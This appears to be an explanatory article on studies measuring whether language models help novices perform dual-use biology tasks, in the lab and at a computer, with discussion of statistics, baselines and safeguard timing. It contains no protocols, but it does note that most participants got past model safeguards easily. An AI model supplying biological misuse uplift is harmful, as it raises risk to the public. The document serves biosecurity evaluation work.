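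This is an example of a floor effect. When a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails, a trial has little chance of showing whether help made a difference. A trial's power is the probability that it will give a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. The researchers planned for 90 per cent power, but with the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

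The DNA task also limited how many people could complete all three core tasks. Only 12 people with models and 14 without assembled the DNA, so help with growing cells could not raise the number completing all three above those totals.

### Cell culture and partial progress

Growing cells was the only core task that most participants completed, so it was the best test of whether models helped. Across all participants, the success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher in the group with models, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 participants who stayed to the end, defined as attending at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5 per cent of those without (P = 0.025).

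Excluding people who dropped out can undo the benefit of random assignment, for example if struggling participants are more likely to give up when they have no model. There is little sign of that here. The second analysis excludes 13 people with models and 12 without, and two of those excluded from each group had succeeded at growing cells.

A better reason for caution is that the researchers tested four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. Even if models had no effect on any task, four independent tests would give at least one significant result about 19 per cent of the time. But the model group also grew its cells about six days sooner on average, so a modest real benefit seems likely.

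Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each person got. They divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with the model than in the group without it. This is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has completed the first four, so a few successful people can raise their group's completion rate on many steps at once.

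A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated that language models make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so the result is better treated as an estimate to test in the next trial.

### The same comparison at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, found a much larger effect. The study gave 57 novices eight sets of biology questions and coding problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5 per cent with the internet alone and over 17 per cent with language models. On a virology test, the average score was 0.051 without models and 0.277 with them.

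Novices with models also scored higher on that test than experts, who averaged 0.222. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

The study randomly assigned participants only for the coding problems, which 47 people with programming experience worked on either with or without models. For the virology test and the other question sets, ten people, most without a scientific background, alternated between working with models and without them. Alternating removes differences in ability between the two conditions, since the same people provide both scores. But the results still depend on ten people, who knew when they had a model and may have expected to do better with one.

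The study's summary says that novices were 4.16 times more accurate with models, but this figure is an odds ratio. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The internet group's accuracy of 5 per cent gives odds of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18 per cent. People with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. If the internet group had been right half the time, the same odds ratio would mean a rise from 50 to 81 per cent, only 1.6 times the accuracy. The odds ratio and the ratio of success rates nearly agree when success is rare in both groups, as in the core laboratory tasks, where they are 0.78 and 0.79.

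The internet group scored close to the floor here too. Participants in the virology test had to pick out every correct statement from a list. Someone choosing at random would succeed about once in 15 tries with four statements and once in 1,000 with ten, so a score of 0.051 may reflect very little knowledge. The model group scored well above the floor, so the effect was still visible. On one of the coding problems, both groups scored zero, so that problem gives no information about uplift.

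### When both groups have the key paper

On one long virology task, novices with a language model did no better than novices without one. The average score was 0.534 with a model and 0.582 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given both groups the published paper that described the method they needed.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that this changed the task from finding information to reading it. If so, much of the uplift on other tasks may come from finding the right source, and a control group with better sources would need the models less. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is one task with about 15 participants, too few to exclude a moderate gain. The researchers could test it by giving half of each group the paper and leaving the other half to find it.

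### People with models and models alone

The study also tested models on their own. On most of the question sets that allowed a comparison, the best model did better than novices who had access to several models.

| Test | Novices with models | Best model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 0.253 | 0.492 |
| Practical biology research | 0.422 | 0.605 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many fields) | 0.278 | 0.211 |

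A novice who copied the best model's answers would have matched its score on the first two tests. Participants instead chose among several models, and about half said they were unsure which to believe. Most also tried to check the answers, although they often knew too little to tell a good answer from a bad one.

The exception in the last row is less reliable than the other results. A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Some of the participants' advantage may therefore come from answers they found rather than from working well with the models.

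A model's score can therefore overstate how much the model currently helps novices. This difference may shrink even if the models don't improve, as people learn when to trust them.

### Why the two results differ

The models are unlikely to be the main reason the two studies' results differ, because both studies offered o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Refusals also explain little of the difference, because the laboratory trial used models without safety classifiers, and in the computer study 89.6 per cent of people with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards.

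The difference between the tasks is a more likely explanation. At a computer, the task ends with an answer, which a participant can copy from a model. In the laboratory, the participant still has to turn a right answer into a series of correct movements, often over several days. A failed experiment can set a participant back by days, compared with perhaps a few minutes for a wrong answer on a screen. Laboratory participants had far more time in total, about 156 hours, but each attempt took much longer.

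Some laboratory skills are also hard to learn from text. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Even so, more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

The participants in the two studies may also have differed in how well they used models. Some people in the computer study had worked in model evaluation or prompt writing. The laboratory participants had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph could have helped identify what had gone wrong. But heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

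Hands-on skill may have mattered less than the results first suggested. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from the DNA task. Before starting any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a 21 per cent success rate for the hands-on part.

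However, many of the 56 had requested several materials, only some of which were right. According to their notebooks, just 29 people used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. The models had often given wrong advice about the choice. If only these 29 could have succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was 12 out of 29, or 41 per cent. That is probably too high for the whole group, because the 29 may have been more capable than the others. But the recount shows that many participants had already gone wrong before the hands-on part.

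### A moving internet baseline

Both studies compared models with "the internet only", which differs from the internet most people now use because search engines often put an AI-written answer above the links. To keep language models out of the control groups, Hong and colleagues blocked these answers and every other AI tool they knew of, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues had participants use a search page that leaves out the AI answers.

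Suppose that in a trial with three groups, 10 per cent of people succeed with ordinary search links, 14 per cent with a search engine that adds AI answers, and 18 per cent with a new chatbot.

| Comparison with the chatbot | Uplift | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary links | 8 points | What language models have added altogether |
| Search with AI answers | 4 points | What the chatbot adds to what people already use |

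A developer assessing marginal risk needs to compare the chatbot with search that includes AI answers. That baseline rises whenever a search company improves its AI answers, so two trials of the same chatbot a year apart could find different uplift. The comparison with ordinary links changes less, which makes it more useful for tracking progress over several years, but it becomes more artificial as fewer people search that way.

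The laboratory trial also barred participants from asking other people for help by email, in chat rooms or on forums. Novices outside the trial could ask for such help, which might reduce how much a model adds.

### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with models from 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that these models no longer make several of the important mistakes in the transcripts, and that they answer poorly written questions much better than the 2025 models did. They conclude that a new trial could find more uplift. This is reasonable, but they tested only the models' advice, and measuring how much better novices would do with that advice requires a new trial.

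Trials tend to fall behind the models they are meant to assess. Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. In medicine, the median randomised trial tests a model released 21 months earlier, compared with 3 months for the median preprint, according to *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026).

The organiser writing for METR suggests running a large trial about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests that developers run before each release. If a trial found more uplift than expected, developers could tighten their safeguards. The organiser notes that this works only if a release can be reversed. For an open-weight model such as gpt-oss, a trial that finishes after the release comes too late.

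A given uplift in a trial also doesn't imply an equal increase in harm. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a five-fold uplift. That uplift is well above the upper limit of 2.62 in the 2025 trial.

### Why neither study identifies the training responsible

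Random assignment lets both studies measure the effect of access to models, but participants could switch freely between models from several companies. Each model combined pretraining, fine-tuning, an interface and sometimes web search. Even if the uplift were large and certain, the studies could not show whether it came from biology papers in the pretraining data, from fine-tuning to give clear explanations or from web search.

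To measure the effect of a model's biology training, researchers would have to randomly assign people to one of two models that differ only in that training, such as the filtered and unfiltered models in *Deep Ignorance*. Those models are much weaker than the ones in the trials, so a developer would probably have to train a new pair.

The trial would also have to be much larger, because results are likely to differ less between two similar models than between a model and no model. By the laboratory trial's power calculation, distinguishing success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent requires about 75 people per group. Distinguishing 10 from 15 per cent with the same power would require about 750 per group. The 2025 trial had 153 participants in total and cost $1.9 million.
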